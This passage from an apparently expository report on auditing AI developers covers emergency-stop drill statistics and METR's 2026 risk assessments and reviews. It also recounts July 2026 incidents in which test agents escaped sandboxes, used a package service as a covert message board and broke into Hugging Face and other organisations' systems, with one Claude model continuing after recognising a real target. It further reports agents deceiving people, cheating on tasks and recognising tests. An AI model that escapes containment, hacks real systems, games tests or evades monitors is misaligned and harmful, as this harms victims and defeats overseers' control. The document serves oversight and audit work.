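The auditor now asks for new drills and chooses the times, including nights and weekends. The staff on duty do not know in advance, though a few senior people must, so that nobody mistakes a drill for an attack. The Cloud Security Alliance's procedure for monitoring systems sets a precedent by having auditors create artificial faults and check that the right people get the right alert within the expected time.

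The reliability of a "no failures" report depends on how thoroughly the auditor looked. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. For the hard stop, the auditor should measure activity on the machines directly, because a status page that reads "stopped" may show only that the system received the order. The auditor should also keep measuring after the sixty seconds are up, in case something restarts.

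In this example, the auditor observes 60 drills in 12 sessions of five. Each drill stops some of the 40 deployments on the developer's original list. All the drills succeed, and the slowest takes 57 seconds. The auditor should report the times as well as the passes, because a stop that always takes about 20 seconds has a comfortable margin, while one that takes 57 could fail after a modest increase in the number of machines.

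The developer understandably refuses to halt everything at once, because that would cut off all its customers. As a result, nobody has tested whether one order can reach every deployment at once. A full-scale drill before a new model opens to customers would be less disruptive and would at least test the arrangement once.

### What sixty clean drills can establish

Let *p* be the probability that the stop fails when someone uses it. If the drills are independent and *p* stays the same, the chance that *n* drills in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving gives:

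*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derived the general form of this bound for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the harm in question. For larger samples, the bound is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Drug-safety specialists call this shortcut the "rule of 3", and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature to 1975.

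| Clean drills | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at one drill a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | One week |
| 12 | 22% | Twelve weeks |
| 60 | 4.9% | About 14 months |
| 299 | 1% | Nearly 6 years |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | About 575 years |

After 60 clean drills, the stop could still fail almost one time in 20, the same limit as for the 60 clean approvals in the previous section. A stop that fails one time in 100 would pass all 60 drills about 55% of the time. A single failure among the 60 would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 4.9% to about 7.7%.

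The formula can also be used in planning, to work out how many trials a chosen bound requires. Carter and Woolson give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes irreversible hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients take an additional protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate is below 31%. That may be enough to justify a larger trial, but Carter and Woolson warn against inferring from limited data that a treatment is harmless. An auditor could also settle for 90% confidence, which would reduce the number of clean drills needed for a 1% bound from 299 to 230. This would be a weaker claim, and the auditor should say so in the report.

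The upper bound is also higher for any subset of the drills. If only 15 of the 60 drills took place at night, the upper bound for the failure rate at night is 18%, even though all 15 succeeded. A reader who sees only the overall bound of 4.9% could easily miss this.

All these figures depend on the drills being independent, which is doubtful. The five drills in each session involve the same staff and software settings, so a fault that affects one would probably affect the others. If all five always succeed or fail together, the auditor has only 12 observations, and the bound is 22%. The right figure is probably somewhere between 4.9% and 22%, but the auditor can't tell where from the drills alone.

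A new model, a new data centre or a reorganised team may also change *p*, and the old drills will then have tested an arrangement that no longer exists. The Cloud Security Alliance sensibly wants developers to repeat their exercises after significant changes, but strictly speaking the count of drills starts again each time. A developer that rebuilds part of its infrastructure every few months might never collect 299 comparable drills.

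The bound no longer holds if the system behaves differently during a drill than in a real emergency. Staff may be more alert when they suspect that an auditor is watching, and a model may recognise the test. More drills do not help, because they only give a more precise estimate of how the stop works during drills. The auditor therefore has to rely more on the stop's design. If the stop cuts off the model's computing power without relying on the model, it matters much less whether the model recognises the drill.

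Establishing a failure rate of 0.01% by drilling one stop would take 29,956 drills, which nobody will run. Two separate stops could in principle establish the same rate with 598 drills in total. If each passed 299 drills and their failures were unrelated, the chance of both failing would be at most 1% × 1% = 0.01%, with about 90% confidence that both 1% bounds hold. Assuming unrelated failures is a strong assumption, because two stops that share a network, a power supply or an on-call team can fail together. The auditor would have to rule that out from the design.

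### From exceptions to a conclusion

The auditor records every result that does not meet the agreed criterion, along with its cause and the evidence for the developer's explanation. In this example, three deployments were not connected to the stop, one of them had an expired waiver, and one past drill failed without a report. The auditor records the phone call to the head of engineering as an observation because it does not breach the criterion as written.

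Sixty successful drills do not make up for the three missing deployments, because the control requires *all* operations to halt and the drills covered only the other 40. I expect many auditors would give a qualified conclusion if the problem is confined to those three. If the developer has no reliable way of tracking where its model runs, the problem affects the whole control, and an adverse conclusion would be more appropriate. Which deployments are missing also matters. The research team's experimental version may be more capable than anything the developer has released, which would make its omission strange.

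A useful report would describe the exceptions and state that the stop worked in all 60 observed drills on the other deployments. It would give the 4.9% bound and the reasons to think the true uncertainty is larger. If the developer connects the missing deployments before the report comes out, the auditor can test them and report the repair, but the stop still did not cover them during the audit period.

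### What a pass leaves open

Even if the developer fixes everything and passes the next audit, the emergency stop still reaches only the copies in scope. It has no effect on stolen weights or on copies that customers run on their own machines. The auditor can list only the known copies outside the scope.

The stop also does nothing about harm that has already happened. An agent may have sent messages, changed records or started programs on someone else's computer, and those programs can keep running after the model halts. Containment failures in 2026, which a later section covers, make this a practical concern.

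An auditor can check whether a developer meets the sixty-second limit without knowing whether the limit is short enough. That depends partly on how much damage the system can do in a minute, which differs greatly between a chatbot and thousands of agents with internet access. It also depends on how long people take to notice a problem. If the monitors take six hours to raise an alarm, halving the limit to thirty seconds shortens the time from the start of the problem to the shutdown by only about 0.1%. An audit of the monitoring would probably be more useful for that developer than another sixty drills.

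### Two teams testing the same stop

The hard stop would suit the two-team comparison described earlier, though the Cloud Security Alliance's project page does not mention one.

The teams should compare more than their final conclusions. One team might read "independently" to mean that either person can act alone, and the other that both must act together, yet both teams might pass the developer because its staff happen to satisfy both readings. The ambiguity would then surface only at a company that satisfied one reading but not the other. It would be better for each team to write down its reading of the control, its list of deployments, its sample and its exceptions before the two exchange notes. If their readings differ, the Alliance needs to rewrite the control. If their readings match but their lists of deployments differ, the guidance on checking the population needs work.

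Giving both teams the same records isolates differences in interpretation and judgement. Letting each team gather its own evidence tests the whole procedure, but it takes twice as much of the developer's time and exposes its secrets to more people. Even then, both teams should watch the same drills and judge them separately, because staff who have just practised with one team will probably do better with the next.

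For a larger set of controls, the percentage on which two teams agree can be misleading. If two teams each assess 20 controls, they might both pass 15, both fail one, and disagree on four, with each team passing two that the other fails. They agree on 80% of the controls, but each team passes 17 of the 20, and two teams passing controls at random at that rate would agree 74.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With only 20 controls, this figure is quite uncertain, and the four disagreements would be more informative than the score.

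Two teams can also agree on a wrong answer. If both had accepted the developer's list of 40 deployments, they would have agreed that the stop covered everything. The organisers could test for this by giving the teams records with known faults, such as a missing deployment or an unreported drill, and counting how many each team finds.

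## METR's pilot at four companies and its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In early 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, investigated four AI companies and formed its own judgement of the risk from their AI agents. It has also reviewed a series of reports in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues that the risk from its models is low. These investigations and reviews are not quite audits, because METR did not start from a fixed set of criteria. An auditor of an emergency stop, by contrast, starts with a written control and checks whether the company meets it.

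METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, though companies including Anthropic and OpenAI let it use their models for evaluations and research. More importantly, it depends on companies for access, since it can examine a company from the inside only with that company's permission.

### Why the pilot looked at companies

METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) described a plan to assess the risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. METR would periodically assess each company "as an entity", whereas the usual practice was to assess a single model around the time of its public release. It would then combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry.

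Assessing a model at release makes sense for harm that customers might do with it, but is less suitable for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Staff may use a model for weeks or months before release, often giving it access to the company's own code and computers, and an assessment at release comes too late for that period. The risk can also change between releases, for instance if a company gives its agents more permissions.

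METR ran the pilot in February and March 2026 at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published its Frontier Risk Report on 19 May. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to some non-public information, including how they used those models internally, according to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026).

METR asked what the companies' internal agents were capable of, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards. A firmly reassuring answer to any one of these questions would be enough to conclude that the risk is low. For example, an agent too weak to escape poses little danger even if it would try, though a company that relies on this weakness has to check again with every new model. Under a control catalogue, by contrast, a missing safeguard counts as missing even when the agents are too weak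 to make it necessary.

### The evidence on capabilities and behaviour

METR tested capabilities with six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended tasks that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. In MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with the research group Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks.

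METR also asked the companies how they used agents, looked at public information about real-world performance, and considered what had not happened. For example, if agents could reliably do the work of a whole research team, somebody would probably have noticed. The strength of this last kind of evidence depends on how likely it is that somebody would notice and say so.

METR found that agents did significant engineering work at the companies. When their progress was easy to check, the agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, which an agent would need in order to hide from its developer.

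It is harder to test whether agents would attempt something harmful, because they tend to behave better when they recognise a test, as METR noted in its *Progress Report December* (2026). This is probably why METR gave little weight in the pilot to behavioural benchmarks and staged demonstrations of misalignment. It relied more on actual incidents, which it took from the companies' published and private reports and from cases where agents cheated on METR's own tasks.

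METR rated the incidents for overreach and deceptiveness. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for instance by breaking out of an isolated environment. Deceptiveness covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection, such as erasing evidence or lying to the user. METR also considered what the companies' training methods rewarded. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overreached to finish the task or appear to finish. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios where an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

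Incidents are better evidence than staged tests in one respect, because the agent was doing real work. But a company can report only the incidents it notices, so a company with good monitoring may look worse than one with poor monitoring. Anyone comparing companies by number of incidents would have to correct for this.

METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

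### What the agents could and could not do

In a "rogue deployment", as METR uses the term, AI agents operate on their own and nobody has approved this or knows about it. METR judged that agents inside the four companies were plausibly both able and motivated to begin one on a very small scale. It also concluded that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation by the company, or keep it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

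This conclusion is more useful than calling the risk "low", because it describes what could and could not happen. However, the reassuring half assumes that the company is investigating or has made a shutdown a high priority, and a company that suspects nothing will do neither. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how soon somebody notices a problem, much as the value of the emergency stop depended on how quickly the monitors raised an alarm.

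The conclusion was also likely to become outdated quickly. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and it published the report about seven weeks after the assessment period ended. That summer, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* People at OpenAI had started those agents for a test, so the incident was not exactly what METR had described, but it suggests that METR was right to put a date on its findings.

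METR intended to repeat such assessments regularly. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026. Those dates match an assessment at Anthropic alone, in which METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR appears not to have repeated the four-company exercise by early December 2026.

### Reviewing a developer's safety argument

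In METR's other form of assessment, the developer first writes down why it thinks the risk is low, breaks this argument into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The reviewer then checks whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the claims together support the conclusion. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's policy is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to "work towards" public external review of these reports.

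The first review came before that policy and covered a trial report that Anthropic wrote in 2025 about sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

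METR began work on 20 August, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave it an unredacted draft of the risk report, a draft review by one of Anthropic's internal teams, sample data from earlier tests of Opus 4's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that the model was below an autonomy threshold.

METR also asked Anthropic to confirm ten assumptions on an "assurance checklist". It had introduced the checklist earlier that year when evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce its performance on dangerous tasks. Another was that METR could read the model's raw reasoning instead of a summary. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers.

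METR then asked for more detail in five areas, and one of these requests led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Models such as Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of bad intentions. If developers penalise suspicious reasoning during training, a model may learn to leave out the suspicious parts and still act on them. Anthropic first said that it had put a negligible amount of this pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the amount might not have been negligible. The first answer could have been wrong without anyone lying, because whoever fills in a questionnaire at a large company may not know everything that other teams did.

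METR's other checks were more limited. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but interviewed only one. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective training compute from earlier models to Opus 4.

An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some problems and partly because METR had received more information. METR's main remaining objection was that a model might learn to recognise tests, or hide simple bad intentions, without any visible reasoning. Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks would not rule this out. METR still agreed that the risk was low, mostly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities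 and earlier models had given little cause for alarm.

### How METR could doubt a premise and accept the conclusion

METR next reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, over about three weeks in February and March 2026. METR sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

This time Anthropic made four main claims. It said that its normal training was relatively unlikely to produce a model with coherent dangerous goals, and that its tests had found no evidence of such goals. It also said that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests. Finally, it said that the model would struggle to do serious harm under the company's monitoring, because it had only a limited ability to reason in ways people could not follow and to carry out complex long-term plans.

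Much of the argument depends on the claim about hiding from the tests, because the clean test results are reliable only if it is true. METR marked its view of this claim as "Uncertain". It thought the model could probably recognise many of the artificial scenarios, and it listed misbehaviour that the tests had missed. In one set of METR's measurements, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs, compared with five for its predecessor, though METR warned that it had used different procedures for the two models.

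METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, because that conclusion had other support, including the claim about limited ability. METR had reservations about that claim too, since Anthropic had not measured hidden reasoning with strong elicitation (a serious effort to bring out the model's best performance). METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

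The last point is reasonable, but Anthropic did not have this evidence when it released the model, so METR was answering a slightly different question from the one Anthropic had faced. For a model used only inside a company, a reviewer would have no public experience to draw on.

Anthropic's private answers reduced some of METR's concerns but added to another. The company had used an AI system to scan its training environments for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power, and it told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic's staff had briefly checked the unscanned environments, so METR softened its objection. Anthropic also said that a test of the model's ability to carry out hidden side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth, but slightly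 more worried that other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

Anthropic revised its report in response to the first draft of the review. METR then wrote a second version of the review, removing two significant and six minor issues, and published both versions. It recommends the first because that version covers the report as METR originally received it, a reason also given on the review's web page (METR, 2026). Someone who read only the second version would not know how much of the report's argument had needed fixing.

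### A survey of 16 employees

METR's third review, published in May 2026, is the clearest example of a reviewer accepting a conclusion but rejecting the argument for it. It covers the section on automated research and development (R&D) in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February. That section addresses the risk that AI systems could take over much of the research in AI, or in another dangerous field, and speed up progress beyond what anyone can manage. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers.

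Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so they could no longer rule much out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The crucial question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought it could.

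The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen this answer, and Anthropic could have reported the same result, even though a 40% chance would hardly justify calling the risk very low. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting employees give any percentage.

The original answers were also less uniform than the final ones. Three employees had said a replacement was likely within three months, and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five, but not those who had given reassuring answers. It said the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no particular reason to suspect strong pressure, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Employees could also see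 from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, which might have made some of them more cautious about saying yes.

METR then learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. The correct result was that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one did not say. Relying on Anthropic's public account, METR had written in its March review that all five had changed their answers. It found the mistake only when it looked at the survey more closely in the next review.

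METR also objected to a step in Anthropic's argument, and no survey could resolve that objection. Anthropic had considered whether AI could fully automate research, but progress might speed up dramatically well before that. For example, AI research could go much faster if AI systems ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

METR concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and months of public use suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in an important field. The IAASB's four audit conclusions don't fit this result well. An auditor might give an unqualified conclusion on Anthropic's statement that "the risk is very low", because other evidence supported it, but would have to give an adverse one on the statement that "our report shows the risk is very low".

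METR again prepared two versions. In the updated one, it removed the objection about the miscounted answer because it expected Anthropic to correct the report, but it had not yet seen the corrections. METR (2026) recommends the original here too, which is wise because an auditor should normally wait for a correction before giving credit for it.

In November 2026, METR reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's August report (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). It again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but thought these models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outside reviewer can therefore agree with a company about the current risk but disagree about whether the company's rules should already have triggered a response.

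### What readers do not get to see

Companies have good reasons to withhold some information about their models, such as commercial secrets and details that would help attackers. In these reviews, Anthropic could redact its own report before publishing it, and could also redact METR's review.

When Anthropic redacted a report, METR could read the full version and tell the public whether the redactions mattered. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. In 2025, METR found the redactions small and justified. It suggested that Anthropic summarise some of the missing information about computing power, and the company added a partial explanation.

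The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. Anthropic said it made four to protect intellectual property and one to protect public safety. METR accepted all five, though it noted that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside.

These checks cover only material that a company includes in a report and then redacts, so a company can avoid redactions by leaving material out from the start. The February section on automated R&D had no redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal evidence that Anthropic had never included. METR did not review whether omitting that evidence was appropriate.

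Anthropic's rights over METR's own text varied, as the table shows. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the October 2026 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

| METR's publication | Anthropic's rights over the text | What Anthropic had METR remove |
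|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Review before publication, to protect confidential information | Nothing |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | Some detail in one minor issue |
| Automated R&D, May 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | Nothing |
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings, October 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | Nothing |
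| METR's own assessment of research speed, November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because the reviewer knows that the company might block a harsh verdict. Anthropic reduced this danger in the two reviews from spring 2026 by letting METR say publicly throughout each review that it was under way, so people would have asked why if a review had not appeared. METR has said that it wants to end general vetoes and allow only redactions.

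The November assessment shows that redactions alone can also leave readers with little to check. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called this figure very uncertain.

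METR could share its main conclusions freely, but not most of the evidence behind them. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates.

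Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what was speeding up the research would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The argument is serious because faster progress elsewhere would increase the risk METR was studying. It is also convenient for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in keeping that information from its competitors.

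Readers of a company's accounts do not see most of the auditor's evidence either, but they know the accounting rules, and a regulator can inspect the auditor's files. The public has to rely on METR's account of its evidence, which METR's own researchers were unsure how to interpret. A second assessor with the same access could judge the evidence independently without publishing any of it.

### Judgement, argument and checklist

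METR's reviews were quicker than its pilot and went deeper into one company's reasoning, but Anthropic chose most of the subject matter. Anthropic's 2025 report, for instance, left out the danger of helping novices make biological weapons, so METR did not assess that danger. A reviewer can still point out some gaps, as METR did with the possibility that research speeds up before it is fully automated. In the pilot, METR chose the questions and gathered much of the evidence, so it was less likely to miss risks that a company had overlooked. METR could still overlook risks itself, and it says that it lacks the expertise in fields such as biology and cybersecurity to judge whether AI research would be the first dangerous kind of research to be automated.

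The two forms overlap in practice. METR relied on its own tests instead where Anthropic's evidence was weak, so its agreement is better evidence about the models than about the quality of Anthropic's argument.

The pilot and the reviews can both reveal problems that a control checklist would probably miss. Suppose a catalogue required a developer to assess whether each new model had reached its capability threshold, and to document the basis. Anthropic's survey would have met that requirement, because Anthropic had asked the question, recorded the answers and followed up on the worrying ones. The problem was in the wording of the answers. Similarly, a questionnaire like the one in the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI would have recorded "negligible" training pressure on the model's reasoning, and only further questions showed that this might be wrong. A checklist also has no obvious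 place for the pilot's finding that agents routinely deceived people on hard tasks, because that finding is about the agents' behavior and does not show that any particular safeguard is absent.

The drawback is that the results are hard to compare. The conclusions in METR's progress report apply to the AI companies collectively, so they do not show which of the four has the best safeguards. The second exercise covered one company and focused mainly on the speed of research, so it cannot show whether the risk of a rogue deployment rose or fell after March. METR's reviews all covered whether the information was adequate, whether the reasoning was rigorous and whether METR agreed. But METR chose which claims to rate separately for each review, and the models became more capable between reviews. A fall in the number of issues from one review to the next would therefore not show that the company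 had become safer.

Another team might also reach different conclusions from the same access. It could choose other open-ended tasks, give more weight to staged tests, or interpret "plausibly" differently. With a catalogue, both teams would at least be assessing the same written statements, even if they disagreed. Repeating METR's work would also require researchers, who are in short supply. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, has said that METR was struggling to hire enough of them, according to Business Standard.

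Adding a fixed set of questions to an otherwise open assessment would restore some of the lost comparability. METR's assurance checklist already works a little like this, since both OpenAI and Anthropic have answered a version of it. METR has also proposed that developers work with it more regularly to produce evidence on their internal incidents, on whether their agents could get away with serious harm, and on how much AI is accelerating their research. If several companies answered the same questions in the same months and let METR publish enough of the answers, readers could start to compare the companies.

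## The 2026 test-environment breaches and what an audit could have caught

Before releasing a model, AI developers test how well it can hack. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that models taking such tests had, without either company intending it, reached the real internet and broken into other organisations' computers. Most containment controls have no track record for an auditor to examine, so these failures are unusually good evidence of which checks would have helped.

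### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The company did not know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

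OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI said in its technical report on the incident that it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It relied on a sandbox to keep them off the internet, but the agents got out through an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help with the test. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live systems. They also copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions and found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

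OpenAI had received warnings for weeks. By 26 May, agents in training had used the same package service to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed some disallowed internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using the service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the service crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

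Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate again. It found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July and told Hugging Face that day, a week after the attack ended.

Some of the evidence for this account comes from outside OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had already reconstructed more than 17,000 events before it knew which model was responsible, so its record of the attack did not depend on OpenAI's. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, and METR and Redwood Research assessed the models' behaviour. But information about what OpenAI's staff knew in June, and why they let the run continue, comes mainly from OpenAI.

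### Anthropic's tests with Irregular

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. The systems belonged to three organisations, and the earliest incident was in April.

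All six runs used an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic test its models. Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic stated in its instructions that there was no internet access, but there was, because the two companies had misunderstood each other.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It realised in all four runs that the target was real, but carried on. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems before the public registry removed it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets in the remaining run and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

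Anthropic started the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. It had identified all the incidents by the next day and began notifying the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. These facts come from Anthropic's own review, which it conducted with Irregular. When it published them on 30 July, it was still discussing an independent review with METR.

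Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems right for the internet connection, which was open, so no model had to break through a barrier to use it. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7's behaviour, because correcting the instructions would not guarantee that a model stops when it recognises a real target.

### Would a document review or a live test have caught the failures?

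The table compares the failures with the closest subjects in the AICM and the Annex. The Cloud Security Alliance's audit guidelines for cloud providers cover infrastructure security, logging and supply chain assurance. Its proposed families of Annex controls include containment and autonomy limits. The matches are by subject only, since the Alliance has not yet defined the Annex controls. The answers in the last two columns are inferences from the companies' accounts, not findings by an auditor.

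| What failed | Closest subject | Document review | Live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaws in OpenAI's package service | Infrastructure security | No | Unlikely |
| Weak barriers behind that service | Containment (Annex) | Possibly | Probably |
| OpenAI's response to the June alert | Incident response | Probably | Probably, with an unannounced drill |
| Internet access in Irregular's environment | Containment (Annex) | Only by comparing both companies' documents | Yes, within minutes |
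| No limits on where Claude could look | Autonomy limits (Annex) | Yes | Not reliably |
| Anthropic's oversight of Irregular | Supply chain assurance | Probably | Yes, if it included Irregular's systems |
| Months without detection at Anthropic | Logging and monitoring | Unlikely | Probably |
| Late notice to the victims | Incident response | Only whether a deadline existed | Only in part |

Nobody could have found the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package service by reading a policy. Human testers with a week to attack the service might well have missed them too. A model as capable as the one in the sandbox would be a more realistic tester, but it would also have to run in a secure sandbox.

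An auditor could avoid this problem by assuming the flaw exists. The developer gives the testers control of the package service at the start, and they try to reach the internet from there. If they succeed, the sandbox depends too heavily on one service, whether or not anyone knows how to break into it. This test would probably have exposed the weakness at OpenAI, which concluded afterwards that it needed several independent barriers.

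The June alert was a different kind of failure because the monitoring worked and people responded. In August, OpenAI was still writing rules on which behaviours must trigger escalation and who decides whether to pause a run. An auditor who asked for those rules in June would probably have found them missing or vague. A drill could have shown how the on-call staff treated a warning about agents communicating with each other.

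At Anthropic, the simplest check would have been to try to load a public web page from a machine in the test environment, which could have found the fault before any model did. Sampling transcripts would have been far less effective. An auditor who read 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six bad runs, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. The machines could also have had internet access in many other runs where Claude never used it, and the transcripts of those runs would not have shown the fault.

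An auditor reading the prompt would easily have seen that it did not limit where Claude could look for the hidden information. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. Stating the scope is easy to add and worth having as a control, but it depends on the model's cooperation. Passing a few live tests would not show that a model always respects the limits.

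A company cannot warn victims of a breach it has not noticed. An auditor can check that the company has a deadline for sending warnings and a named person responsible for meeting it. A drill can measure how long that person takes to send a warning after someone reports a breach, but it reveals little about how long a breach would go unnoticed. At Anthropic, the earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, while warnings took about three days once the company had identified the incidents.

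### The problem of hindsight

These answers probably make an audit look more effective than it would have been, because we now know which service to worry about. OpenAI had chosen the package service partly because it reduced direct contact with the internet. In June, an auditor with limited time could easily have counted it as a safeguard and spent the day on something else.

The timing of an audit would have mattered too. OpenAI replaced the compromised service on 6 July, and the agents found a new way out within two days. An annual audit could have tested the old service, reported it fixed, and still missed the attack.

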